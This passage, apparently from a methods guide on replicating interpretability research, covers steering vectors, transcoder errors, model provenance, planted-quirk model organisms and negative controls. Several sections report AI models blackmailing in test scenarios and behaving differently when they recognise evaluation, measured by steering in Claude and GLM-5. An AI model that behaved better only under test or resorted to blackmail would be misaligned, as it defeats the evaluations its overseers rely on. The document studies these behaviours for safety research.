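Specificity matters when a claim names one concept among many similar ones. In Hollowell's replication, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Hollowell also searched 47,274 documents for the passages that activated each vector most strongly, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20. A team steering with the "afraid" vector could reasonably claim an effect of fear, but not an effect specific to "afraid" rather than "scared".

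As a separate steering test, a team could add the "calm" vector while the model writes short stories, then ask readers who do not know which stories were steered to rate how calm each story is. This positive control can reveal that the steering is too weak or has the wrong sign before the team runs the blackmail experiment. The team can also use it to choose a layer and strength without looking at blackmail rates.

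### Emotion vectors in other models

Several teams have extracted Anthropic's emotion vectors from open models. Anthropic found that the direction in which the 171 vectors varied most matched human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second direction matched ratings of arousal, or how intense and energetic an emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in two smaller models.

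| Model | Study | Stories per emotion | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Hollowell | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Van der Ben and colleagues | 9 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Van der Ben and colleagues | 9 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The 0.83 correlation is only loosely comparable with the Claude result, though it looks like a successful replication. Van der Ben and colleagues report the highest correlation across all layers and two sets of stories, and they used different human ratings from Anthropic's. On stories written by Apertus, the valence correlation in Gemma-4-E4B fell to near zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. Anthropic used a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude, and a team that chose the same relative depth in Gemma-4-E4B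 would probably have found little sign of valence.

A high valence correlation is also weak evidence that any single vector is good. Comparing pleasant with unpleasant emotions pools hundreds of stories on each side, even when each emotion has only nine stories. The vectors for "desperate" or "calm" could be very noisy without affecting the overall pattern much. Steering experiments depend on those single vectors, though Van der Ben and colleagues did no steering.

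Much of the pattern exists before the model does any computation. Hollowell built a second set of vectors from Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent each token before the first layer. These vectors already had a correlation of 0.48 with valence, but only 0.18 with arousal.

A correlation can match the original and still be too unstable to count as a replication. For arousal, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, almost identical to Anthropic's 0.66, but only in later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. Hollowell required results to be stable across layers and sets of emotions, and therefore did not count arousal as replicated. In the study by Van der Ben and colleagues, the correlation for arousal depended on the source of the stories, and with stories written by Apertus it did not exceed 0.21 in either model.

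Each model has its own coordinates, so a direction in one can't be compared directly with a direction in another. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) instead measured the similarity between every pair of 21 emotion vectors within each model, then correlated those similarities between models. Across five model families, the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.92, except for the base version of Gemma-3 1B, which correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model. Its activations all pointed in nearly the same direction, which makes cosines between them unreliable, so Jeong does not interpret the low correlations as evidence of different emotions.

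Changing the extraction method had a much larger effect than changing the model. Jeong compared vectors computed while a model read about an emotion with vectors computed while it wrote about one. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Varying eight details of the writing method, including the layer, the token position and the number of prompts, reduced agreement to between 0.02 and 0.03 in both models. Numerical precision also had an effect. A team that compares its vectors with published ones could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between models.

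The choice of layer alone can determine whether an extraction works. In SmolLM2-1.7B, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* found an average cosine similarity between different emotions of 0.96 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.36 halfway and 0.93 at the end. At the first and last of these layers, a "happy" vector would be almost the same as a "sad" one. Noise also makes vectors less alike, so a low average does not prove that the vectors are good.

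### Filling in the missing details

Anthropic did not release its code, so anyone repeating the study has to guess some of the settings. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeats the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B and lists six missing details, including which layers and tokens to steer and how to calculate the model's preferences between activities. Later teams can use the list to test whether those guesses affected the results.

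Hong had previously run a smaller version with 50 stories per emotion. With 1,200 per emotion, the vectors matched the right emotion to 9 of 12 short scenarios, up from 6. Hong credits the additional stories, but an improvement of three could easily be chance with only 12 scenarios, and the old and new vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so the extra stories had not changed them much.

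In Claude, the more an emotion was associated with activities the model preferred, the more steering with it tended to increase the model's preference for activities (correlation 0.85). In Llama, the correlation was reversed, at −0.962, and only 3 of 35 emotions moved preferences in the expected direction.

Hong attributes this to a difference between the models, with positive emotions raising Llama's preference for helpful activities but lowering its preference for unsafe ones so much that the average fell. Some evidence supports this explanation. Steering with "grateful" had raised the average in the smaller study, which used similar vectors but included fewer kinds of unpleasant or unsafe activity. But the effects were tiny. Steering with "content" lowered Llama's average preference score by 4.6 points, while steering with "blissful" raised Claude's by 212. Hong also steered only one layer,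 whereas Anthropic may have steered several. A separate test, such as whether steering with "content" makes Llama write more contented stories, would help show whether the vector worked as intended.

Two of Hong's checks initially gave wrong results because of coding errors. One tested whether each vector promoted its own emotion word. It counted only 9 of 171 vectors that did, because the code looked for "excited" without the space that normally precedes a word, and the model uses a different token when the space is included. The corrected count was 57. The other check used an outdated list of positive and negative emotions. Both corrections turned a failure into a pass, which is a reason to inspect the code behind the passing checks just as closely.

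### A feature for coffee

Labelling is an additional problem for sparse autoencoder features. Researchers usually give a language model some texts that activate a feature and ask it to describe what they have in common. The resulting label, such as "coffee", depends only on when the feature is active, not on how the feature affects the output. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's researchers therefore also used steering to check their labels. When they raised a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activation, the model's advice for getting to a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across the bridge.

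Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested these claims with public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They managed to extract features and steer with them, but the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and they had difficulty telling features on similar themes apart. Relying on a label is risky because a feature can look like a coffee detector on the examples someone used to name it and still respond to something else, such as the coffins in the title.

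A replicating team could pick a feature with the right label, steer at one strength and see no effect, even though another layer or a neighbouring feature would have worked. It could also get the expected effect from a feature whose label is wrong. Ronge and colleagues could not test Claude 3 Sonnet, and they assume that similar models contain similar features. Their results are good evidence that demonstrations on a few selected features do not establish reliability, but weaker evidence about how well Anthropic's features work.

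### Detecting a concept without controlling it

A vector that detects a concept perfectly may still fail to control it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this with simple completions, such as "Paris is the capital of". To check whether a layer held the answer, Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to find the most likely word, and also trained a small neural network to extract the answer from the same activations.

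A team can use logit-lens accuracy to judge whether steering is likely to work before running any steering experiments. Across 24 simple concepts, this accuracy predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained network recovered the right answer more than 70% of the time for all five types of question, but the logit lens never did, and steering near the middle of the model had no effect. The information was present in a form that adding a vector could not use. Billa validated this check only for single-token answers, so it may not help with a behaviour such as blackmail.

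In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some of these vectors reliably distinguished texts that expressed a concept from texts that did not, but adding them made the models express the concept less, and subtracting them made the models express it more. This reversal was consistent across prompts.

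In everyday systems too, a signal that detects something can produce the opposite when it is increased. A house's heating runs hardest when it is cold outside, so its power use is a good detector of cold weather, but turning the heating up makes the house warmer. Torop and colleagues do not claim to know why this happens in language models, but they found a recognisable sign of it in the later heads that also detected the concept. Adding a normal vector pushed those heads' activations towards the pattern for the concept being present, while adding an inverted one pushed them towards the pattern for its absence.

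They used this sign to decide when to reverse a vector, without generating any text. The correction improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. A replicating team that checked only for separation would have approved the inverted vectors, and might then have reported evidence against a real mechanism. But the vectors came from single heads, so it isn't clear how often vectors for a whole layer, such as the emotion vectors, are also inverted.

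### Features that only seemed to be active

Errors in code can be harder to spot than noise, because they can produce plausible numbers. In an earlier study of rhyming, Jacopin measured activations of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 for three rhyme features at the final token of a poem, when all three should have been exactly zero. The incorrect values suggested that the model itself was using those features at the point where steering worked.

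A transcoder has to read the residual stream just before the MLP it imitates. Jacopin's code read it just after, when the MLP had already added its output. The transcoder still returned numbers that looked normal.

Jacopin found the fault by testing how well the transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output. If a transcoder gets the right input, its features should add up to something close to that output. With the input from before the MLP, the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the output was 0.945 at layer 25. With the input from after the MLP, the reconstruction was worse than predicting all zeros. Jacopin had also checked the transcoder's decoder, which turns features back into activations, but it was working correctly. The steering results depended only on the decoder, so they were unaffected.

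Good reconstruction does not guarantee good features. A cosine of 0.945 leaves about 11% of the squared length of the output unexplained, and a plan for a rhyme could be in that part. Checking reconstruction also doesn't show whether a team has chosen the right features. In a comparison on Llama, Jacopin's steering at first raised the target probability by only 0.0000006. The code had ranked features by their effect within their own layer, although a cross-layer transcoder's features also write to later layers. When Jacopin ranked them by their largest effect on any layer, steering raised the probability by 0.87 to 0.92.

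A team can check a difference-in-means vector, which has no reconstruction error to measure, by extracting it with two separate pieces of software and comparing the results. Jeong did this for one Llama model and got a cosine similarity of 0.999998 between the results.

### Setting a threshold in advance

As with tuning a prompt, a team should decide whether a vector is good enough without looking at the steering results.

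One option is to use the measurement error to set a threshold for which differences count. Hollowell (*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, 2026) compared six versions of Gemma 2 and decided in advance to ignore any difference between two correlations smaller than 0.15. Only 45 emotions had human ratings, so the standard error of such a difference is about 0.14. Valence correlations in the six models ranged from 0.71 to 0.78, so none of the differences between them reached the threshold.

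The same study shows why a team needs to know which source of error matters. Resampling the stories changed the valence correlations by only about 0.003. In the earlier replication, resampling the 45 emotions gave a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.85 for Gemma 2 27B, which includes Claude's 0.81. Adding human ratings would therefore improve the comparison with Claude much more than adding stories would.

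For steering, a team can calculate how accurate its vector must be from the smallest effect its experiment can detect. Suppose the baseline is 20%, a perfect vector would raise it to 60%, and the team has enough runs to detect a rise to 50%. Under the same assumptions as in the table of sampling noise, the vector needs a cosine of at least 0.77 with the true direction. Two independent estimates of the vector should then have a cosine of at least 0.60 with each other. If their cosine is lower, the team can collect more texts before it runs the experiment.

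Two of Hong's criteria show how a threshold set without this kind of reasoning can be too easy to pass. One required at least 5 of the 171 emotion vectors to correlate with the model's preferences more strongly than 0.3. With 64 activities, two or three would be expected to pass by chance, and many of the vectors are so similar that they would tend to pass or fail together. The actual count was 139, so the result is not in doubt, but a much weaker result would also have passed. The other criterion required a steering correlation stronger than 0.4 in either direction, so the inverted result of −0.962 counted as a pass.

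Choosing a cutoff beforehand prevents a team from moving it to suit the result, even though any cutoff is arbitrary. A vector with an agreement of 0.59 is hardly worse than one with 0.61, and another team could reasonably have set a different cutoff by assuming a different effect or planning more runs. Teams should therefore publish the measured values so that readers can apply their own cutoff. If moving the cutoff slightly changes the conclusion, the evidence was weak.

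A null result from a vector that fails a quality check is inconclusive, as it is when a positive control fails. A clear effect is still evidence if random vectors of the same length do not produce it, and a better vector would probably have produced a larger effect.

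## Establishing which model was tested

Two different models can share a name, so a team can extract a good vector from the wrong model. For example, the early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's emotion study blackmailed far more often than the released one. A replicating team needs a record of exactly which weights, version, precision, tokenizer and software produced the original result.

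### What a model's name leaves out

| Item | What to record | How it can change an internal measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Revision, and a hash of each file | Different weights give different activations for the same text |
| Base or chat version | The full name of the version | Training a model as an assistant changes its activations and its baseline |
| Fine-tuning history | Starting model, data, method and random seed | Two models can behave alike but work differently inside |
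| Numerical precision | Bits per number, in the model and in the analysis | Rounding shifts activations and can hide small differences |
| Tokenizer | Revision, and the exact tokens measured | Code can read the score of the wrong token |
| Chat template | The full text that reaches the model | Extra text moves the token positions and changes the activations |
| Inference software | Version of each library, and the hardware | The same calculation can run in a different order or with different approximations |
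| Transcoder or autoencoder | Revision, size, and where it reads the activations | It determines which features a team can find |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so two teams with matching hashes almost certainly have the same file. A chat template is the pattern of markers and standard text that software puts around a user's message.

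The text around a task can change the effect of steering even when the weights and the task stay the same. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered six models towards or away from refusing requests, in ordinary chat and in an agent format with instructions for using tools. In the agent format, Gemma-3-12B reached half of the maximum effect at 62% of the strength it needed in chat. Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more strength, although that increase was no longer clear when Pinto left out the highest strengths. The agent prompts were 144 or 158 tokens longer and lacked the chat prompts' instruction to comply, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Chat templates usually add much less text, but using the wrong one could still make a steering vector look stronger or weaker than it is.

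The choice of transcoder can matter even more. When Jacopin steered Qwen3-0.6B towards the word "myself", the word's probability was about 6,000 times higher with one transcoder than with another. Jacopin concludes from the full set of experiments that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder and not on the model. The Qwen comparison supports the claim that the transcoder matters, but it is harder to establish that the model doesn't. The transcoders that gave the largest effects existed only for Gemma and Llama, so the model and the transcoder changed together.

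### Different numbers from the same weights

In an earlier study, Jacopin steered Llama 3.2 1B and reported a probability of 0.777 for the injected word. After changes to the software that ran the model, the same weights gave 0.687. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and later layers can magnify the difference. An update can also replace a step with a faster approximation. Jacopin does not say which change caused the drop. Both values are far above the 0.1 that Jacopin requires for a change in behaviour, so both would have met the requirement, but another team could easily have mistaken the drop for a weaker effect.

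A team can check for drift by rerunning an old experiment before starting new work. Before expanding the experiment in which models wrote a whole line, Jacopin repeated the smaller version on rebuilt software. The counts matched in all 16 conditions, as did the lines the model wrote by always choosing the most likely token. This rules out drift as an explanation for any difference between the results of the smaller and expanded experiments.

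A tokenizer error is harder to notice because the result is still a valid probability, just for the wrong token. Jacopin's code was supposed to measure the probability of "myself" on Qwen3, but it measured "self" because it relied on a wrong assumption about the marker that some tokenizers add at the start of a text. A program that skips the first token to get past that marker will skip part of the text if there is no marker. Hong's check on emotion words failed for a similar reason, a missing space. Both errors are easy to catch by converting the token back into text and reading it.

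Numerical precision matters in the analysis as well as in the model. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how closely the arrangement of vowels inside speech models matches the acoustic differences between them. When they switched their distance calculations from single precision (about seven significant digits) to double precision (about 16), one similarity score rose from 0.794 to 0.891.

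The error came from computing cosine distance as 1 minus the cosine. Some vectors pointed in such similar directions that the distance between them was about 0.000001, so the subtraction cancelled most of the digits and rounding determined which vowels seemed closest. The largest errors were in layers that Khaous and Wisniewski did not report, and none of their conclusions changed. The nearly parallel activations in Jeong's study of Gemma-3 1B suggest that language models can have the same problem.

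Khaous and Wisniewski add that recalculating in single precision would have made their two sets of numbers agree and hidden the error. A rerun at the original precision can reproduce a rounding error exactly, so a replicating team should also repeat the analysis at a higher precision. This cannot undo rounding in the model itself, such as the 4-bit compression in the Gemma 4 blackmail study.

### The version requested and the version loaded

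Downloading a model by name usually gets the latest revision. A team can request a specific revision instead, but Pinto points out that this records only what the team asked for. To establish which revision the computer loaded, the team has to record it while the program is running.

Khaous and Wisniewski used eleven models from a public website. Their computer held two revisions of six of these models, and they discovered too late that their code had not recorded which revision it used. Recording it would have taken almost no effort, and without that record nobody can be sure of repeating their reported results with the same weights.

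Software can also replace the weights during an experiment. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, compared language models that explain security flaws in code. They ran the models with Ollama, a program for using language models on a personal computer. When Ollama first loaded two of the models, it automatically converted them to new weight files. It used the old files for the first requests and the new files for the rest. The team had recorded the files' hashes only at the start, so its original report listed the old files even though the new ones had produced most of the answers.

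For one of these models, the new file was identical to the weights of the team's own model, Tantular, so from then on the team was comparing Tantular with itself. In a generalisation test, the same fault would have looked like perfect agreement between two models.

Ghifiardi and Rachman now check the files after each part of an experiment and treat the results as exploratory if anything has changed. They plan to record a hash for every response and exclude any response whose hash is missing or different. They also could not reproduce their own published finding that 57% of Tantular's explanations were grounded in the evidence. They had not kept the individual outputs, and the code version they had recorded did not exist when the run began, and a hash of the weights would not have solved either problem.

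Matching hashes also leave the template and the software unchecked. The original team could cover these by publishing the model's exact scores and some activations on a few fixed prompts. A replicating team that gets the same numbers before it intervenes has tested the weights, tokenizer, template, precision and software together. If the numbers differ, the team can look for the cause before the difference is confused with the effect of the intervention. Small differences are normal on different hardware, so the original team should also report how much its numbers vary between machines.

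### Training a model to have the same quirk

Fine-tuning history matters most when researchers create the model they study. A model organism is a model trained to show a particular behaviour, or quirk, often to test whether interpretability tools can discover it. Unlike the circuits planted with Tracr, the mechanism behind the quirk is unknown. If the original weights are unavailable, a replicating team may train its own model to have the same quirk.

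Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They trained 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They started from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, and used seven training methods. In six methods, they trained a finished model on example chats, documents containing the quirk, or pairs of answers where the preferred answer showed the quirk, using each type of data with and without unrelated data. In the seventh, they built the quirk into the preference data from OLMo's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

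They also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model is trained on text generated by a teacher model. Most teachers came from the first group, and each student started from a different base model than its teacher.

If one model showed its quirk more often than another, a tool might find that quirk more easily for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, roughly 30% of the time for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 76% for submarines. They then tried four tools:

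- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its score was the share of answers that identified the quirk.
- For steering, they added the average difference between the activations of the trained model and the original one. A language model that did not know the quirk then tried to guess it from the steered text.
- The logit lens and a variant called the Jacobian lens turned the same activation differences into likely words. The score was the probability given to words related to the quirk.

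The activation oracle's results varied widely:

| How the model got its quirk | Average accuracy of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk built into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on example chats | 28.9% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
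| Distillation, teacher trained on preferences | 5.6% |

No simple correction would make these models comparable. The ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Adding unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Submarine models trained on synthetic examples were generally harder to interpret than those trained on existing text, even though they mentioned submarines about as often.

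Changing the order of the training data made little difference. This suggests that a team can follow a published recipe with a new random seed and still compare its results with the original. But Szablewski and colleagues tested reordering only on the cake quirk, which the tools rarely found in any model, so low scores may have hidden some variation. Their models were also small and their quirks harmless. Larger models could vary more or less.

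A replicating team could therefore match the original quirk and its rate, use the same tool correctly, and still get less than half the original score. The safest option is to use the original weights, and Szablewski and colleagues have published theirs. If the original weights are unavailable, the team should follow the original training method and data as closely as possible and report how often its model shows the quirk. It should also record the starting model, because the tools generally worked better when they compared the trained model with it.

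Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in several ways, including by distillation. A replication team can then check the original result on a model made with the original recipe, and use the other models to check whether the result generalises. If the tool finds the quirk only in the first model, the positive control has succeeded and the team has found a limit on how far the result generalises. If only a distilled model is trained and the tool finds nothing, the team cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or its own model was unusually hard to interpret.

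### When the original model is closed

Many prominent results come from models whose weights are not public. Outsiders can send prompts to Claude, for example, but cannot read or change its activations. Even tests of behaviour are hard to repeat, because the company that hosts a model controls the software and settings around it.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a hosted model's answers in June and August, using the same pinned version and equivalent prompts. One component of the model's bias had halved while a related one had not changed, so a single summary figure could have missed the drift. The model also reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs, but in all of the later runs under settings meant to recover the June behaviour. The paper recommends recording the model's version, the date of each test, and the model's answers to some fixed questions.

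Settings can also change between test dates. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) repeated a published test at a later date with reconstructed settings and got a different result. A same-day comparison using the same model identifier linked the difference to a group of six settings. It could not show which of the six was responsible, or whether the company had also changed the model between the two dates.

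To study activations, outsiders have to use an open model as a substitute, but this has advantages. Anyone can keep a copy of the exact weights, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. Researchers can also run tests that the original team did not report, as Jacopin did by replacing the newline state in every layer. A positive result also shows that a mechanism is not peculiar to one company's model, as Ma and Rui showed for part of the rhyme result using Gemma-3-27B.

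Negative results are harder to interpret, because using a substitute model usually changes several things at once. In Jacopin's rhyme study, the model, the transcoder (10 to 2,000 times narrower than Anthropic's) and the search for features all differed from the original. The patching test avoided the differences in transcoder and feature search, but it still used a different model.

### Testing introspection on Llama

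Jack Lindsey, who led the rhyme study, also tested whether Claude models can detect changes to their own activations. Lindsey (2026) injected a vector for a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a strict success if the model answered yes, did so immediately, named the concept and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four criteria in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Other versions of Claude did worse, and base models showed no sign of the ability.

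An independent researcher repeated the test on the open model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The researcher injected vectors for "love" and for text in capital letters, at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt. There were no strict successes in 400 trials, and no false positives in 80 trials without an injection. Tests at three other layers also found nothing.

This was a generalisation test, because Llama is a different model from a different developer. Lindsey's result for Claude would stand even if Llama could not introspect. The Llama result bears on the broader claim that any large model with assistant training can introspect. Llama 405B was a reasonable choice for testing that claim, since few open models are closer to Claude in size and training. But the Llama result counts against the claim only if the test could have detected introspection in Llama.

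The injection evidently worked. Llama named the concept at high strengths, although it wrote nonsense, and at low strengths it wrote coherently but did not mention the concept. The vectors therefore carried the right concepts and the code added them to the model, so this result is a positive control for the injection. It does not show that the prompts and scoring could detect a strict success. Neither do the 80 trials without an injection, because a model that always answered "no" would pass them.

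The total of 400 trials also makes the test look more sensitive than it was, because each combination of concept, strength and prompt had only 20 trials. If Llama had succeeded 20% of the time in one combination and never in the others, the test would have had about a 1% chance of missing it. With a 5% success rate in that combination, the chance would have been 36%.

The small number of concepts is a bigger weakness. Suppose a model always detects one concept in five and never detects the rest. Its overall success rate would be 20%, but a test with two randomly chosen concepts would miss the ability 64% of the time, however many trials it included. Both concepts had worked on Claude, but they might not be among the ones Llama could detect.

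The researcher ran Llama at 8-bit precision to make it affordable and acknowledged that this could have disrupted the activations. To check, a team could run a smaller Llama model at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision and compare the effects of the injections. The team could also give the scoring model written examples that meet all four criteria, to confirm that it scores them as successes.

A better positive control would run the whole test on a model that is known to pass. No open model is known to meet the strict standard, but Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can detect that something is wrong without identifying the concept. If the Llama code reproduced that result on one of those models, Llama's failure to report any injection would be more informative. Otherwise, the Llama result would be inconclusive.

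That control would still not test whether the code can detect a model naming the right concept. To test that, a team could train an open model to report injected concepts, then try it on concepts left out of training. Such a model might be an easy case, so passing this control would show that the code can register a strict success, but not that it would detect a weaker natural ability.

The researcher tentatively concluded that introspection depends on the way Anthropic trains Claude. The evidence for this is weak because Claude and Llama also differ in architecture and data, and possibly in size, which Anthropic does not disclose. The two studies also used different injection software. Anthropic could remove the software difference by running the Llama study's public code on Claude Opus 4.1. If the rate of strict successes was still close to the original 20%, Llama's failures would be much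 better evidence of a real difference between the models.

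## Negative controls that a positive control cannot replace

If the scoring model in the Llama introspection study had counted every answer as a strict success, it would still have passed a positive control that used written examples of success. The 80 trials without an injection would have revealed the fault, because all 80 would have been scored as successes when none should have been.

A positive result is weaker evidence the more often the instrument gives false positives. If an instrument detects 90% of real effects, a positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 18 when the false-positive rate is 5%, but by only 1.5 when it is 60%. The positive control would give the same result in both cases.

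### One rival explanation at a time

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) follows the rule that each control should isolate exactly one rival explanation. The table applies this rule to the main negative controls in interpretability.

| Negative control | What the team does | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Zero dose | Runs the steering code at a strength of zero | The software changes the output by itself |
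| Random direction | Adds a random vector of the same length | Any push of that size has the effect |
| Unrelated concept | Adds a vector extracted in the same way for another concept | Any vector extracted from text has the effect |
| Shuffled data | Mixes up the labels before extraction, or patches in activations from the wrong example | The procedure has the effect without the right information |
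| Matched random parts | Ablates or patches the same number of other heads in the same layers | Interfering with any similar part has the effect |
| Untrained network | Applies the method to a network with random weights | The method finds such patterns in any network of that design |

Random directions are usually the easiest control to beat. Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.016 when *d* is 4,096. A random vector of length 10 therefore adds about 0.16 units along the direction that produces the effect. Vectors extracted from text tend to overlap more, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation lay in 50 directions, the typical cosine between two extracted vectors would be about 0.14, nine times as large. This may be why a vector extracted with shuffled labels in *What Would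 Falsify It?* reproduced most of an effect that a random direction had not.

Shuffling can also fail unnoticed. The Pythia study translated activations from one model into another, and its control was meant to give each prompt the translated activations of a different prompt. For 13 of the 396 prompts, the code returned the prompt's own activations because no other prompt had the same length. The researchers disclosed this and repeated the control on the other 383 prompts, with much the same result.

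One patching experiment may need several of these controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) attributes an effect to its circuit only if the effect is larger than in each of two controls. The first patches random heads from outside the circuit, which tests whether the choice of heads matters. The second patches the circuit's heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different words, which tests what information the heads carry.

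### A bookshelf and a blackmail test

A model that can distinguish a safety test from real use might behave better in the test. To check for this in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic steered the model away from evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. The researchers computed four vectors from contrasting prompts. One vector was the activations for a prompt about an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, minus the activations for a prompt about an AI having a conversation.

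They also steered with several control vectors built from sentence pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These vectors represent unrelated concepts and are probably a stricter control than random directions, although the model's system card calls them random. The researchers applied every vector at all layers, at roughly the highest strength that did not produce strange output.

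In automated audits, where another model investigates and scores Claude's behaviour, suppressing the testing vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made Claude mention less often that it might be in a test. The controls had substantially smaller effects, but so did the other three evaluation-awareness vectors. Because the result comes from the most effective of four vectors, it is fairest to compare it with the most effective control rather than the average one.

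The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) repeated this approach on GLM-5, an open model released in February 2026, using a blackmail scenario. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the institute's LessWrong post, reports that unrelated vectors had large effects. One came from the sentences "She placed the book on the top shelf" and "She placed the book on the bottom shelf". It changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector computed from contrasting evaluation and deployment prompts.

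Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf eliminated it, and GLM-5 often wrote that it was in an evaluation. The institute's team also tested the model on mathematics and tool use to make sure steering had not badly damaged it. A team that had tested only the targeted vectors and these abilities could have reported a successful replication.

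General damage is a poor explanation for the bookshelf result, since it would probably have changed behaviour in the same way in both steering directions. The vector may instead overlap with the model's representation of being in a test. If so, the experiment would still be evidence that evaluation awareness affects blackmail, even though the vector was meant to represent a shelf. But Smith also reports that a vector could make GLM-5 mention evaluations less often while making blackmail rarer in the runs that did not mention them. Evaluation awareness alone does not easily explain that pattern.

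According to the summary, the institute's researchers think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real difference in how models behave under test, but want more work before anyone relies on them. That seems right, because the bookshelf result weakens the claim that the targeted vectors act only on evaluation awareness but doesn't show that evaluation awareness has no effect.

The results for GLM-5 and Claude do not contradict each other. Anthropic found the difference between its testing vector and its controls in the audits, whereas the institute measured blackmail. Claude's blackmail rate stayed near zero with every vector, so that test could not have revealed a difference between targeted and unrelated vectors. The institute also steered in both directions, while Anthropic only suppressed its vectors. Researchers would need to run the same sentence pairs on both models, in both directions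 and on the same tests, to find out whether the models differ.

### Erasing a persona from nine models

In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that answer questions on behalf of an imaginary user. Telling a model that the user likes risk also changed unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. They call this leakage.

To find out what carries the leakage, they erased four directions from the activations in roughly the last third of each model. They erased each direction by resetting the activations along it to their values in a run with no persona. They then measured how much of the leakage disappeared and how much of the persona's intended effect on risky choices remained.

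For the positive control, they erased the four directions along which the risk persona changed the activations most. This removed between 97% and 103% of the leakage in each of the nine models; above 100%, the choices moved slightly past their starting point. For negative controls, they erased random directions and the directions for two unrelated personas, a punctual user and a detail-oriented one.

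In the first five models, random erasures removed at most about 1% of the leakage. The next four models gave more varied results:

| Model | Leakage removed by the persona's own directions | By random directions | By unrelated personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 1% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 85% | 90% |

Gemma 4 passed the positive control perfectly, but erasing four random directions worked almost as well. The random erasures also reversed the persona's intended effect on risky choices. Erasure was so destructive in this model that passing the positive control meant very little.

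Without the negative controls, Gemma 4 might have looked like the best result in the study. Ren and colleagues built a set of directions meant to remove leakage while sparing the intended effect. In Gemma 4, erasing these directions removed 102% of the leakage, more than in any other model, and preserved 97% of the intended effect. Random damage does not explain why so much of the intended effect survived, but an instrument this unstable is a poor basis for concluding which directions carry leakage. Ren and colleagues kept the numbers in their table and did not count the model as a successful replication.

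They added the random-direction check after running Gemma 4, which would normally be suspicious because a team can invent a check to get rid of an awkward result. The exclusion is easier to defend here because Gemma 4 also failed a side-effect limit they had set in advance, scoring 0.277 against a maximum of 0.15. Its other main results met their criteria, so excluding it did not hide a model that contradicted the theory.

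The result for GPT-OSS-20B is less clear. It passed the random control, but erasing the unrelated personas removed 65% of the leakage. Ren and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between those personas and the directions that carry leakage, and treat it as a limitation of the control. But it also limits the claim about their main candidate, a set of directions separating a persona with a distinctive style from a default one. Erasing these directions removed 96% of the leakage, 95 percentage points more than erasing random directions but only 31 more than erasing the unrelated personas.

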